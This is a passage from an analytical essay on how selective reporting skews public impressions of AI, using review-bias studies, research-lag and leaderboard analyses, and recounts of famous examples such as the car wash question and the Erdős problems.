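Karaman considers whether the over-represented extremes cancel out and leave the average right. They didn't, but the average was only about a tenth of a star too high. Angry guests were more over-represented than delighted ones, which would be expected to lower the average, but there were so many more delighted guests that their milder over-representation outweighed it.

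Asking every guest for a review reduced the spread of ratings to about the right level, or slightly below it, but did not correct the average. Delighted guests were still more likely than others to agree.

The reviews also exaggerated the spread of opinion much less than the doubling in the bell-curve example. Guests who posted without a request had private ratings that were about 14% too spread out, but their public ratings were only 6% too spread out. One reason is that guests who gave a 7 still posted at about half the average rate. The other is that guests who went to the website on their own saw the hotel's average rating next to the button for writing a review, and they tended to shift their own rating toward it. Of those who had privately given a 2 out of 10, 40% posted something better than the equivalent one star, compared with only 4% of those who gave a 2 and came through the survey,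 which didn't show them other people's ratings.

All these comparisons assume the survey represents all guests, but only about 2% answer it. If people with strong feelings are also more likely to answer the survey, the table understates the distortion.

One further finding needs more caution. When 151 American hotels in the group tried the requests, their one-star reviews on TripAdvisor fell by an estimated 48%, perhaps because angry guests who have complained once feel no need to do it again. If so, a feedback button inside a chatbot might keep some failures out of public view. But the trial lasted a week, and Karaman counted reviews over 120 days. A typical hotel would have collected about ten surveys in that week, with an unhappy guest at perhaps every second hotel. The estimated fall is one review for every seven hotels. If complaining privately explains the fall, more than a quarter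 of those unhappy guests would otherwise have posted one-star reviews, which seems high.

### Not worth posting, or forgotten

Brandes and colleagues propose that many people with moderate opinions would post a review but forget or put it off, and that this happens sooner after an unremarkable stay than after a wonderful or dreadful one. Most researchers instead assume that these people keep quiet because they get little out of posting.

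The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about how a reminder email would affect reviews. If people with strong opinions get more out of posting, they should be the most likely to respond to the reminder, and reviews should become more extreme. But if people with moderate opinions have dropped out, the reminder should bring them back and make reviews less extreme.

A large European travel site let the researchers test this on 189,842 hotel bookings in 2017. The site randomly chose whether to send each customer's first review reminder one, two, five or nine days after the trip ended. Among reviews posted on the first day, 55% were extreme if the customer had just received a reminder and 61% if not. The researchers counted ratings of 1, 2, 3 and 6 on the site's six-point scale as extreme, and two other definitions gave similar results. Comparisons on later days were also similar.

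The highest and lowest ratings both became less common relative to those in the middle, and in most comparisons the two changes cancelled out in the average. Anyone tracking only the average rating would have concluded that the reminder had no effect on people's hotel reviews.

The experiment shows that an email nudge brings back moderate reviewers. It is less clear that they had stayed away because they forgot, since the email also linked to the rating form, which made posting easier. Brandes and colleagues accept that other explanations may also play a part. They describe an Airbnb experiment in which a reminder with a $25 coupon produced less extreme reviews than a reminder alone, a difference that is hard to explain by forgetting.

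### How far the comparison with AI goes

People with middling experiences of AI very probably stay quiet too, as they do about products. Somebody whose chatbot has written a passable email has nothing to brag or complain about. Stories about AI would therefore lean toward the extremes even if no skeptic or promoter had a point to prove. The experiment with the last product also suggests an easy way to collect better anecdotes, by asking people what happened the last time they used AI instead of asking for their most striking experience.

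Purchasing bias may also have a counterpart in AI use. People mostly give AI tasks they expect it to manage, so their experience could make a system look more capable than it is, even if every user reported every result. The review studies can't test this, but if it happens, everyday use would not be a random sample of the system's capabilities.

The spread of ratings, though, measures something different from *J*. All sixty students heard the same songs, so the spread of their ratings measures how much they disagreed about one CD. *J* compares tasks, so it could be high even if everybody agreed about each task. Hotel ratings are a slightly better match, because one guest may get a quiet room and another the room above the bar, but they still depend on the guest's taste as well as the room. Taste can lead two people to give the same song one star and five stars, but it has no bearing on whether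 a chatbot has miscounted the letters in a word.

Hotel guests also review a stay they would have had anyway, whereas people hunting for AI failures try many tasks to find bad results, and companies preparing a launch can search just as hard for good ones. Since the gap between the best and worst results grows with the number of tasks people try, searching should produce more extreme examples than reacting does. Star ratings also stop at one and five, and guests who can see a hotel's average tend to give ratings closer to it. People who post AI's successes and failures have no such average to see. The 14% from the hotels is therefore a poor guide to how much the public examples exaggerate AI's jaggedness, and is probably too low.

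Review sites at least put praise and complaints on one page, often with a count for each star rating. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017) found that shoppers notice both biases and try to allow for them, but only partly succeed even with that help.

Reviews also can't show whether AI's public examples make it look better or worse on average, because the error in the hotel reviews came from the hotels having more delighted guests than angry ones.

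## Studies of how AI failures and successes get selected

AI researchers rarely have anything like the hotel group's private survey, which recorded opinions that never became public. But they can measure some of the choices behind a published result, such as which models academics test or how many versions of a model a company tries before it puts one on a leaderboard.

### Old failures beside new successes

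Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, agreed with the usual complaint at the time that hype about language technology was a problem, but argued that researchers were also understating what the best systems could do.

Bowman gives the example of a sound 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang showed that adding misleading text to reading passages fooled many leading systems but not people. The score of the best system they tested fell from 81 to 39 out of 100. By 2019 a newer system scored 69 on the same altered passages, cutting the error by about half. Yet a prize-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

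Bowman checked how common such delays were by taking a random sample of ten papers that analyzed language models at NAACL 2021, a leading conference. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a Google model from fall 2018. The median lag was nearly three years. Ten papers is a small sample, and when Bowman repeated this for another conference later that year, the median lag was two years. Either lag is long enough to matter, because newer models can be much better. BERT did slightly worse than guessing on one test of common sense, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

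Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time and that researchers have reasons to stick with models they know. But companies announce successes as soon as they have them, while careful studies of weaknesses come out years later and describe older models. A literature review will therefore compare the newest systems' successes with older systems' weaknesses, and part of the unevenness it finds will come from the difference in the systems' ages.

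The earlier bell-curve example shows how much this could matter. Suppose two generations of a system each have a true *J* of 1, and the newer one is better at every task by one human standard deviation. If a review takes its successes from the newer system's best 5% of results and its failures from the older system's worst 5%, the apparent *J* is 2.59, compared with 2.10 when both come from the same system. The errors in the average also no longer cancel, and the average of the examples is half a standard deviation below the newer system's true level. Even if each generation were perfectly even across tasks, with a *J* of 0, the apparent *J* would be 0.5.

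Some underclaiming comes from misusing a theoretical argument rather than from a failed test. In 2020 Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, if "meaning" refers to the relationship between language and the world outside it. Bowman finds the argument convincing under that definition. But it doesn't show how well a system will do at a task that takes place entirely in text, such as translation, and several later papers cited it as though it did.

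### Tests built from a system's mistakes

Bowman's remaining case study concerns adversarially collected tests. The builders of such a test typically ask people to question a particular system, reward them for finding questions it gets wrong, and use those questions as the test.

A system that would answer 99,000 of 100,000 possible questions correctly would score zero on a test built from the other 1,000. A much worse system, which could answer only 50,000 of the questions, would also score zero on a test built from its own mistakes. Because each test includes only questions the system gets wrong, people can't tell from the scores which system is better or how good either one is. Models that resemble the system a test was built from will probably share many of its mistakes and do badly too.

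Many language questions have debatable answers, so even a careful person will sometimes disagree with the majority. The same method would give that person a score of 0% by building a test only from those disagreements. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", but leaves open whether the tests are a fair way to compare two systems.

The zero also depends on the system repeating its mistakes. If some were bad luck, its score will rise on a second try through regression to the mean. Some builders use weaker models than the ones they want to test to filter out questions, which avoids a guaranteed zero but can still distort the score by any amount.

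The tests are still useful because a collection of mistakes can help people fix a system. The harm comes when others cite the scores without mentioning how the questions were chosen. Bowman found papers that used results from one such test to claim that language models ignore negation or struggle with numerical reasoning, without telling readers how many questions the failures were drawn from.

### How far published tests trail the best models

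Bowman's samples predate ChatGPT and include only a handful of papers. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined the same delay on a much larger scale. They began with 112,303 records of papers published between January 2022 and April 2026, and kept 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or coding.

A language model read each title and abstract and recorded which models the researchers had tested. Gringras and Salahshoor looked up those models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale where GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. For each paper, they took the best model it covered and measured how far that model trailed the best one publicly available at the time of the test.

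Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap between the model used and the best model available was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. About 17% of papers used the best model available. The gap widened by about four points a year because new models came out faster than researchers switched to them.

The size of the gap depends heavily on assumed test dates, because only 18% of the papers with readable full text said when testing took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication, then tried other assumptions.

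| Date of testing | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Day of publication, unless the paper gives a date | 14.84 |
| 180 days earlier, unless the paper gives a date | 10.45 |
| 365 days earlier, unless the paper gives a date | 3.83 |
| Only papers that give a date | 3.52 |

The lag is well established, but its size is uncertain for two reasons. The papers that give a date may come from unusually careful researchers, so 3.52 could be too low for the literature as a whole. Many papers also name the model only as "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor treated as GPT-3.5, an old model. When they took account of what ChatGPT ran on at the time, the median gap was still 9.01.

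Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, a share that has grown over time. Of the papers with full text that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, only 21% reported whether that feature was turned on.

Gringras and Salahshoor found that the models tested in papers with negative conclusions did not trail the frontier by a significantly different amount from those in papers with positive conclusions. The estimated gap was 0.29 points smaller for the negative papers. Testing old models can therefore make published successes look less impressive as well as making failures look worse. The date mismatch that Bowman described arises when someone compares these papers with company announcements about new models.

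The lag also doesn't show that any particular conclusion is wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat the tests with better models, and they say they don't know which results would change.

*Frontier Lag* also contains a more dramatic number, which needs more care. Gringras and Salahshoor start with a score of 80.8% by Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. They then imagine nine downgrades, such as a cheaper model, no extended reasoning, no tools and a simpler harness. For each downgrade *k* they estimate the fraction of performance that remains, *G*, and multiply the fractions together:

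$$G_{\text{total}}=\prod_{k=1}^{9}G_k\approx 0.12$$

This would leave a score of about 9.9%. The multiplication assumes that each downgrade lowers the score by the same fraction whatever else has changed, but tools might make up for some of the lost reasoning. Only three of the nine fractions were measured directly on this test, and Gringras and Salahshoor based the other six on the closest public comparisons they could find.

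Four of the fractions also mix a change of settings with a change of model. For example, the simpler harness supposedly leaves 53% of performance, but that comparison also switches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gringras and Salahshoor disclose all this and present the 0.12 as an illustration, not as a finding that academic papers capture only an eighth of what AI can do.

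Their count of papers with several problems at once is more reliable. Of the 8,921 papers they could judge in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, 8.9% tested a model at least 12 points behind, used minimal settings or left important ones out, and drew a conclusion about AI in general with no human comparison. The figure rises to 36.8% if a paper needs only one of the last two problems, a general conclusion or no human comparison, in addition to the others.

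### More papers about limitations

Another way to look for failure hunting is to count papers about what language models do badly. For *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 250,000 papers published between 2022 and early 2025 from a large preprint server and leading conferences, then used keywords to narrow these to 64,110. A language model rated how much each abstract discussed the limitations of language models on a scale from 0 to 5, and 14,648 papers scored 3 or more.

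By early 2025, papers on the limitations of language models made up over 30% of all language-model papers. On the preprint server, the share of all papers that were about language models had grown nearly eightfold since 2022, while the share about their limitations had grown more than 28-fold. At the conferences, the share of language-model papers that discussed limitations peaked at nearly 38% in early 2024 and then settled at around 35%.

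The count includes many papers that aren't mainly about failures. Half of the 14,648 received a 3, for discussing one or two limitations in moderate detail without making them the main subject. Only 559 received a 5, the rating for papers entirely about limitations. The model that rated the abstracts also tended to rate them higher than human experts did, so the true count is probably lower.

Many of the limitations also have little to do with low ability. When Kostikova and colleagues grouped the preprints by topic, social bias accounted for 17% and security risks for 16%, compared with 11% for reasoning. A paper on tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous advice counts as a paper on limitations, even though the chatbot may be very good at the task it should have refused.

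The rising share shows that researchers pay more attention to limitations than they used to, but not that they exaggerate them. They might be looking harder for failures, catching up after neglecting them, or finding more problems because more people were using the systems. To tell these explanations apart, somebody would have to compare the published failures with results on all the tasks the researchers tried. Even if 30% of papers discuss limitations, the literature could still make AI look better than it is if the other 70% report only good results.

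### Trying many versions and publishing one

Research on successes comes closer to counting the attempts behind them. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows people two anonymous answers to their prompt, asks which is better and turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions in private and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Google tested ten private versions, and Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. The team saw none from academic laboratories.

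Most of the team worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they started the study after noticing that the site seemed to show one of their models less often than its rivals. They therefore had a stake in the findings, but they also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

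This is about what chance would produce. The margins of error were roughly 21 points each way. If these are 95% margins, two identical copies should differ by about 12 points on average, and a company that submitted 27 identical copies and published the best score would overstate its model's score by about 22 points.

Companies usually test versions that differ, which gives them more to choose from. Singh and colleagues also submitted two variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. The team simulated larger numbers of versions, but the paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 from twenty, which is hard to reconcile.

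Some of the gain from choosing the best-scoring version can be real. If that version is better and the company releases it, customers get a better model. The part due to luck disappears when someone repeats the test, and customers don't get the real part if the company releases a different version. According to Singh and colleagues, the leaderboard's rules did not guarantee that the released version was the one that had scored well.

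Companies can also make a model better at the tasks used to showcase it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's additional training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Such training makes the model's abilities actually more uneven, as well as making them look that way, so honest reporting would not remove the unevenness.

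Developers can also choose which prompt wording to use when reporting a score. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) looks at embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that computers can compare it. For most of these models, the published score was higher than the median score across a range of plausible prompts. Developers may not have intended this, since it would happen if they reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development. Users who copy that prompt may get the published score, but those who write their own should usually expect a lower one.

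### Choosing the tests

A developer who runs only one version of a system, and runs it once, can still change the result by choosing which datasets to test it on. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this with a deliberately silly way of comparing two time series (measurements taken at regular intervals), which discards the first quarter of each series and then applies the standard method. The altered method beat the standard one on all twenty datasets the researchers chose to report from a large public archive, but it was no improvement on the full archive.

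Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, asked how many serious methods would also benefit from a favorable choice of datasets. They ran thirteen forecasting methods on thirteen datasets, then looked for small groups of datasets that would make each method look good. Papers in the field typically use three to six datasets.

With a suitable choice of four datasets, six of the thirteen methods (46%) could come first, and 77% could finish in the top three. With three datasets, 54% could come first and 92% make the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but 77% of methods could still make the top three.

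Selecting datasets helped inconsistent methods most. Informer and TCN ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and someone could pick five datasets that made either look like the best method. Promoters of a consistent method have fewer flattering results to choose from. If the same is true of chatbots, a less consistent one will be easier both to showcase and to mock.

Roque and colleagues show what cherry-picking could achieve, but they don't show that anyone did it. They even apply the term "cherry-picking" to a random choice of too few datasets. The 46% figure is not an estimate for AI companies, because forecasting methods are much narrower than chatbots.

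*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the announcements of 139 models that eleven developers released in 2025. The developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% were each used for only one model. The most popular benchmark, a mathematics contest, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. OpenAI highlighted ten benchmarks it had created itself.

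The developers also disagreed about what the tests measured. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. Others listed it under reasoning or work by AI agents, and xAI once put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". The same good score could therefore appear as a peak in different skills, depending on which developer reported it.

All this gives developers plenty of room to choose flattering tests, but Baack and colleagues didn't measure how much they use it, which would require the scores the companies left out. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) arranged developers' published results in a table of 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations, and 89.7% of the cells had no score. A similar table from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own tests, was only 35.8% empty, though it covered just 14 benchmarks.

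A score can be missing for reasons other than poor performance. A company can't report results on a test that didn't exist yet, and it has little reason to report a test that every good model passes. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests that the best models have nearly mastered. In such cases the developers probably left out very good results, which could make a model look weaker or more uneven than it is.

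Gaps in multilingual testing are harder to excuse. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports that 35% of the model releases it examined included no multilingual test, and only 4 of 23 models came with safety tests in several languages. If those models do badly outside English, readers won't learn it from the announcements.

The most direct test of whether companies train for the benchmarks they publish scores on, or choose flattering ones, found no statistically significant evidence of either practice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the statistical method behind the ECI, used that method to estimate each model's ability twice, first from benchmarks on which any leading company had published a score and then from benchmarks on which none had. Either practice should have made the companies' models look better on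 the first group, but the differences were not much larger than those from dividing the benchmarks at random.

This is reassuring about the overall level of ability, and about *Frontier Lag*, which would overstate the gap if new models' ECI scores were inflated. But the test can't detect a company that skips a popular benchmark because its own model did badly, since a benchmark counted as published even if only one company had used it once. The unpublished benchmarks were also newer and harder on average, which makes the comparison less precise.

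### Which selection is larger

These studies use different units, and most of them don't measure how much a published picture differs from the complete one. Gringras and Salahshoor report one difference on two scales, which allows a very rough comparison. Among papers that tested a model when its maker already had a better one of about the same age, the median shortfall was 12.63 ECI points, or 112 points on Chatbot Arena. At that conversion rate, the model tested in a typical academic paper trails the best available one by about 93 Arena points, or about 31 if we count only papers that give the date of testing.

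In experiments by Singh and colleagues, publishing the better of two scores instead of a random one raised the published score by 8 or 9 points when the models were identical copies and by 19 points when they were different versions. In their simulations, choosing among ten or twenty versions raised it by 50 to 100 points. The academic lag therefore looks larger than the gain from choosing between two versions and roughly comparable to the simulated gain from choosing among many. This comparison can't be more precise because the conversion rests mostly on one pair of OpenAI models from 2023.

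These two distortions push the average in opposite directions, but the lag doesn't measure failure hunting, since papers with positive conclusions have it too. To measure failure hunting, researchers would need to count the tasks people tried before they found a failure worth publishing, and none of these studies did. Showcase selection is better documented, because Singh and colleagues counted private versions and repeated the practice themselves.

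## Famous failures and successes, counted again

For a few famous examples, someone has since measured how often the result occurs. This can show that the example was luck and fades on repetition, that it was real and typical, or that it was real but rare. Three of the examples below were first presented as failures and two as successes.

### Walk or drive

A Mastodon post made the car wash question famous in February 2026. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a user called Kevin asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four said to walk, which would have left the car at home. The post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* reports that skeptics took such answers as proof that AI is less intelligent than its reputation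 suggests.

Four answers are a tiny sample. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each of 53 models the question once, and 11 got it right. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 were right some of the time.

The overall success rate hardly changed, from 21% on the first try to 20% over the 530 later ones, but some individual results were flukes. The 11 models that passed the first time were right in 75% of their later tries, and the 42 that failed were right in 6%. By the same arithmetic as for two tries per task, roughly 70% of the variation in first answers came from real differences between models and the rest from luck. Perplexity's Sonar was the luckiest, since it was right the first time and wrong the next ten. Even its correct answer rested on the argument that producing the food to replace the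 calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving.

The question is harder for people than the jokes imply. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, put it to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, and 71.5% correctly said to drive. Scoring each answer as right or wrong gives a human standard deviation of √(0.715 × 0.285), or 0.45, so a model that always says "walk" has a z-score of −1.6. If 99% of people had answered correctly, the same model's z-score would be about −10, which the jaggedness index would clip to −3 with the example limit. Some of the 10,000 probably clicked without thinking, though.

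Newer models' results depend a lot on their settings. The blogger chorrocks, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, tried a version of the question on consumer chatbots in May 2026, and 21 of 51 new runs failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 failed with extended reasoning turned off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. The text around the question also matters. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 100 of 100 tries when the question came with only a short reasoning template. When the same template was part of a longer prompt, the model was right in 0 or 6 of 20 tries, depending on the prompt. Someone hunting for failures and someone showcasing successes could therefore each get a perfect result for their side from the same model.

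*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the failure extends beyond this one question. The researchers first increased the distance to the car wash. Six of the seven open models they tested switched to "drive" only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, as if the question were mainly about distance.

They then wrote 100 everyday scenarios with an unstated condition, such as that the car has to be at the car wash, and gave each a near-identical twin in which the condition no longer applied. For example, somebody who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk. The ten models, as they stood in July 2026, chose correctly in 80% to 100% of tries when the condition applied. They did worst in scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, choosing correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. Asked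 whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models correctly chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

The twins exposed the opposite mistake in Claude Opus 4.6. It was right essentially every time the condition applied, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the same cautious option when caution was no longer needed. Similarly, a model that has merely learned to say "drive" would pass Wunderlich's test without thinking about the car. Some of the apparent improvement since February may therefore come from a habit of choosing the cautious answer.

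A harsher test makes models look much worse. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Wu and colleagues used adversarial filtering, which meant rewriting requests and keeping those that a strong model got wrong. The best of twelve models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 14.4%, although it scored 99% on the scenarios by Li and colleagues when the condition applied. The formats also differ, since Wu and colleagues required models to spot the problem and refuse, while Li and colleagues offered two options. Wu and colleagues say they designed their test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often models fail in everyday use.

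The car wash failure was therefore real, and typical of models in February 2026. It was also typical of how they answered questions about things that have to be somewhere else, but much less typical of how they answered practical questions in general.

### The r's in "strawberry"

Failure hunters also like an older example, in which chatbots insisted that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation, described by Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, is that language models receive text as tokens, which often contain several letters, and so have to learn each token's spelling indirectly. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) disputes that this is the fundamental problem. It found that errors rose sharply when a letter occurred more than once in a word, which makes "strawberry", with its three r's, harder than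 most words.

But the failure was typical of a wider weakness. On *CharBench* (2025), a test of four kinds of question about the letters in words, models averaged 50%, and the best, GPT-4o, scored 71%. Counting how often a letter appears was the easiest of the four by a wide margin. Models had more trouble saying where in a word a letter first or last appears, though those failures never became famous.

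By early 2026 many models could answer the original question, but Rabe and colleagues report that recent ones still made mistakes on small variants, which suggests that the fix was partly confined to the example. Their own experiment shows that testing a model on "strawberry" alone can make the problem look solved when it isn't. They trained two small models that were alike except that one also received information about the spelling of each token. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the ordinary model answered two and the other answered three. But on 2,450 other counting questions, the model with spelling information was right only 27% of the time, compared with 13% for the ordinary one.

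*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested several other small open models, which did no better. Their letter-counting accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. None of these counts covers the leading models of late 2026, and neither does the clip about the e's in "seventeen", which came from an older voice model.

### A bell on the llama's tail

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander posted images in which DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, mixed up the parts of a scene. A commenter called Vitor thought this happened because it lacked an internal model of the world. Alexander bet him $100 that by June 2025 an AI would correctly draw at least three of five scenes, as Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* recounts. The scenes included a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick.

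The terms allowed ten images per scene, and one correct image was enough. This rewards a system's best performance over its usual one. A system that draws a scene correctly 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries.

DALL-E 2 had managed none of the five. Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed that Google's Imagen had managed three. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to evaluate AI output, had his staff check the images, and they accepted only one. The count fell because the judging was stricter, not because Imagen's later results were less lucky.

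Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, later scored every image from two newer systems. DALL-E 3 got the man looking at a cat in a top hat right in 9 of 10 images, the farmer with a red basketball in 2 of 10, and the other three scenes in none. Under the terms of the bet, it succeeded on two of the five scenes, but only 22% of its 50 images were correct. Midjourney got none of its 50 right.

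In June 2025 ChatGPT's GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and Alexander won. The failures had been real and typical of image generators for at least a year and a half before that. The prompts had been public for three years, so success on them alone can't prove that the general problem was fixed. GPT-4o still failed when Alexander asked for a fox wearing lipstick and reading a newspaper, with a basketball under its arm and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the specific terms but objected to the suggestion that AI had mastered such scenes in general.

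### Problems that nobody had solved

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, now collected on a website. After OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro helped Neel Somani solve number 281, the mathematician Terence Tao called the result perhaps the clearest case yet of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. But in a new database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, the success rate was 1% to 2%.

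Tao said that people who make no progress have little incentive to report it, and that when they do, their reports spread less widely. In an interview with Wong in *The Edge of Mathematics*, he said that one large crowd badly wants AI success stories and an equally large one wants to dismiss all AI progress.

The word "solved" also covers different achievements. Scientific American reported that AI had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding solutions that were already in the literature. The Decoder reported Tao's caution that the problems differ enormously in difficulty and that many of the easier ones had never received serious study.

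OpenAI's later results were harder to dismiss. In May 2026 one of its models disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. OpenAI said it had tested the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, but didn't say how many. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which resolved three more Erdős problems. OpenAI put the cost of each result at less than $2,000, but as Willison (2026) noted, it didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried twenty problems for each one it solved, for example, the cost per solution would have been closer to $40,000.

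Adamczewski and Bloom chose the problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* before testing the models, so successes can be counted against all the problems tried. Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, picked 68 open conjectures that were especially difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and a computer checked their proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

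Further attempts with GPT-6 Astra suggest that little of this was luck. Apart from a few borderline cases, it either solved a conjecture every time or never did. It solved one of the two conjectures again in all five further attempts and the other in all three. It also solved three that it hadn't solved within the original budget, one in two of four attempts and each of the other two in one of three. One of these was a 1931 conjecture of Erdős's, which it disproved. But successes were rare, and 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures solved none of them.

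Luck also matters less here than it does with the car wash, because a proof is valid even if only one try in three finds it, whereas a chatbot that gives good advice only one time in three is useless. Mathematicians have mostly failed at these conjectures too, so even a 3% success rate is high compared with people's. The number of attempts mainly affects what someone should expect from the next attempt and how much it will cost. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions.

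### Research questions with short answers

First Proof found that AI is much more useful for research mathematics than a 3% success rate might suggest. It tests AI on questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not published, so a model can't look up the proof.

Eleven mathematicians released the first ten questions in February 2026 and gave everyone about a week to solve them. OpenAI said that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that AI systems together solved at least six. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* stressed that no single system came close to solving all ten. We know how many questions there were, but the test had few controls. Nature reports that the organizers didn't officially verify the answers and had no independent way to rule out human help.

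In the second round, which Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch*, the organizers themselves ran the AI systems on ten new questions. Thirty expert referees judged 39 answers from four systems without knowing who had written them, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. Seven of the ten questions received at least one passing answer. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The second round used different questions four months later, so it didn't exactly repeat the first, but its results make OpenAI's claim of about half plausible and suggest that the success was real and typical of questions like these.

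The two mathematical tests gave different results mainly because they used different problems. Every First Proof question had a short proof that somebody had already found, while many of Bloom's conjectures had remained unsolved despite decades of work. The claim that "AI can do research-level mathematics" covers both tests, so a reader can learn very little from it about how often AI will succeed.

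### Which examples get recounted

None of these five examples was pure luck, but five are too few to say much about famous examples in general. If 45% of all famous examples were pure luck, a random sample of five would still include none of them about 5% of the time.

The five aren't a random sample either. When somebody posts a chatbot's mistake, others can try the same prompt within minutes, and a mistake that nobody can reproduce is less likely to become famous. Recounts of famous failures may therefore find few flukes. Developers can also read about famous failures and train their models on them. Li and colleagues warn that the viral car wash question may have inflated the scores in their own test. A famous failure is thus a poor measure of progress unless people also test variants of it.

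Success rates are harder to check when companies keep their attempts private. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test of 68 conjectures, points out that the most impressive Erdős results came from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about how they got them. OpenAI published computer-checkable versions of its ten August proofs, so anyone can confirm that they are correct, but not how many problems the company tried.

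## How uneven AI looks when the tasks are fixed in advance

Famous examples can't show how uneven an AI system is overall, because somebody chose them. To measure that, testers have to choose the tasks before they know how AI will do on them, then publish every result.

The 2023 experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier" only partly fixed its tasks in advance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic work to 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. On 18 of the tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was over 40% higher in quality. On one further task, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

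But the researchers chose that last task because it was beyond what GPT-4 could do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) cites the experiment as the most direct evidence that AI can help with one task and do harm on another that looks similar. The experiment is good evidence for that, but it can't show how common the harmful tasks are, because the researchers decided in advance to include 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do and one that it couldn't.

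### Tasks that take people equally long

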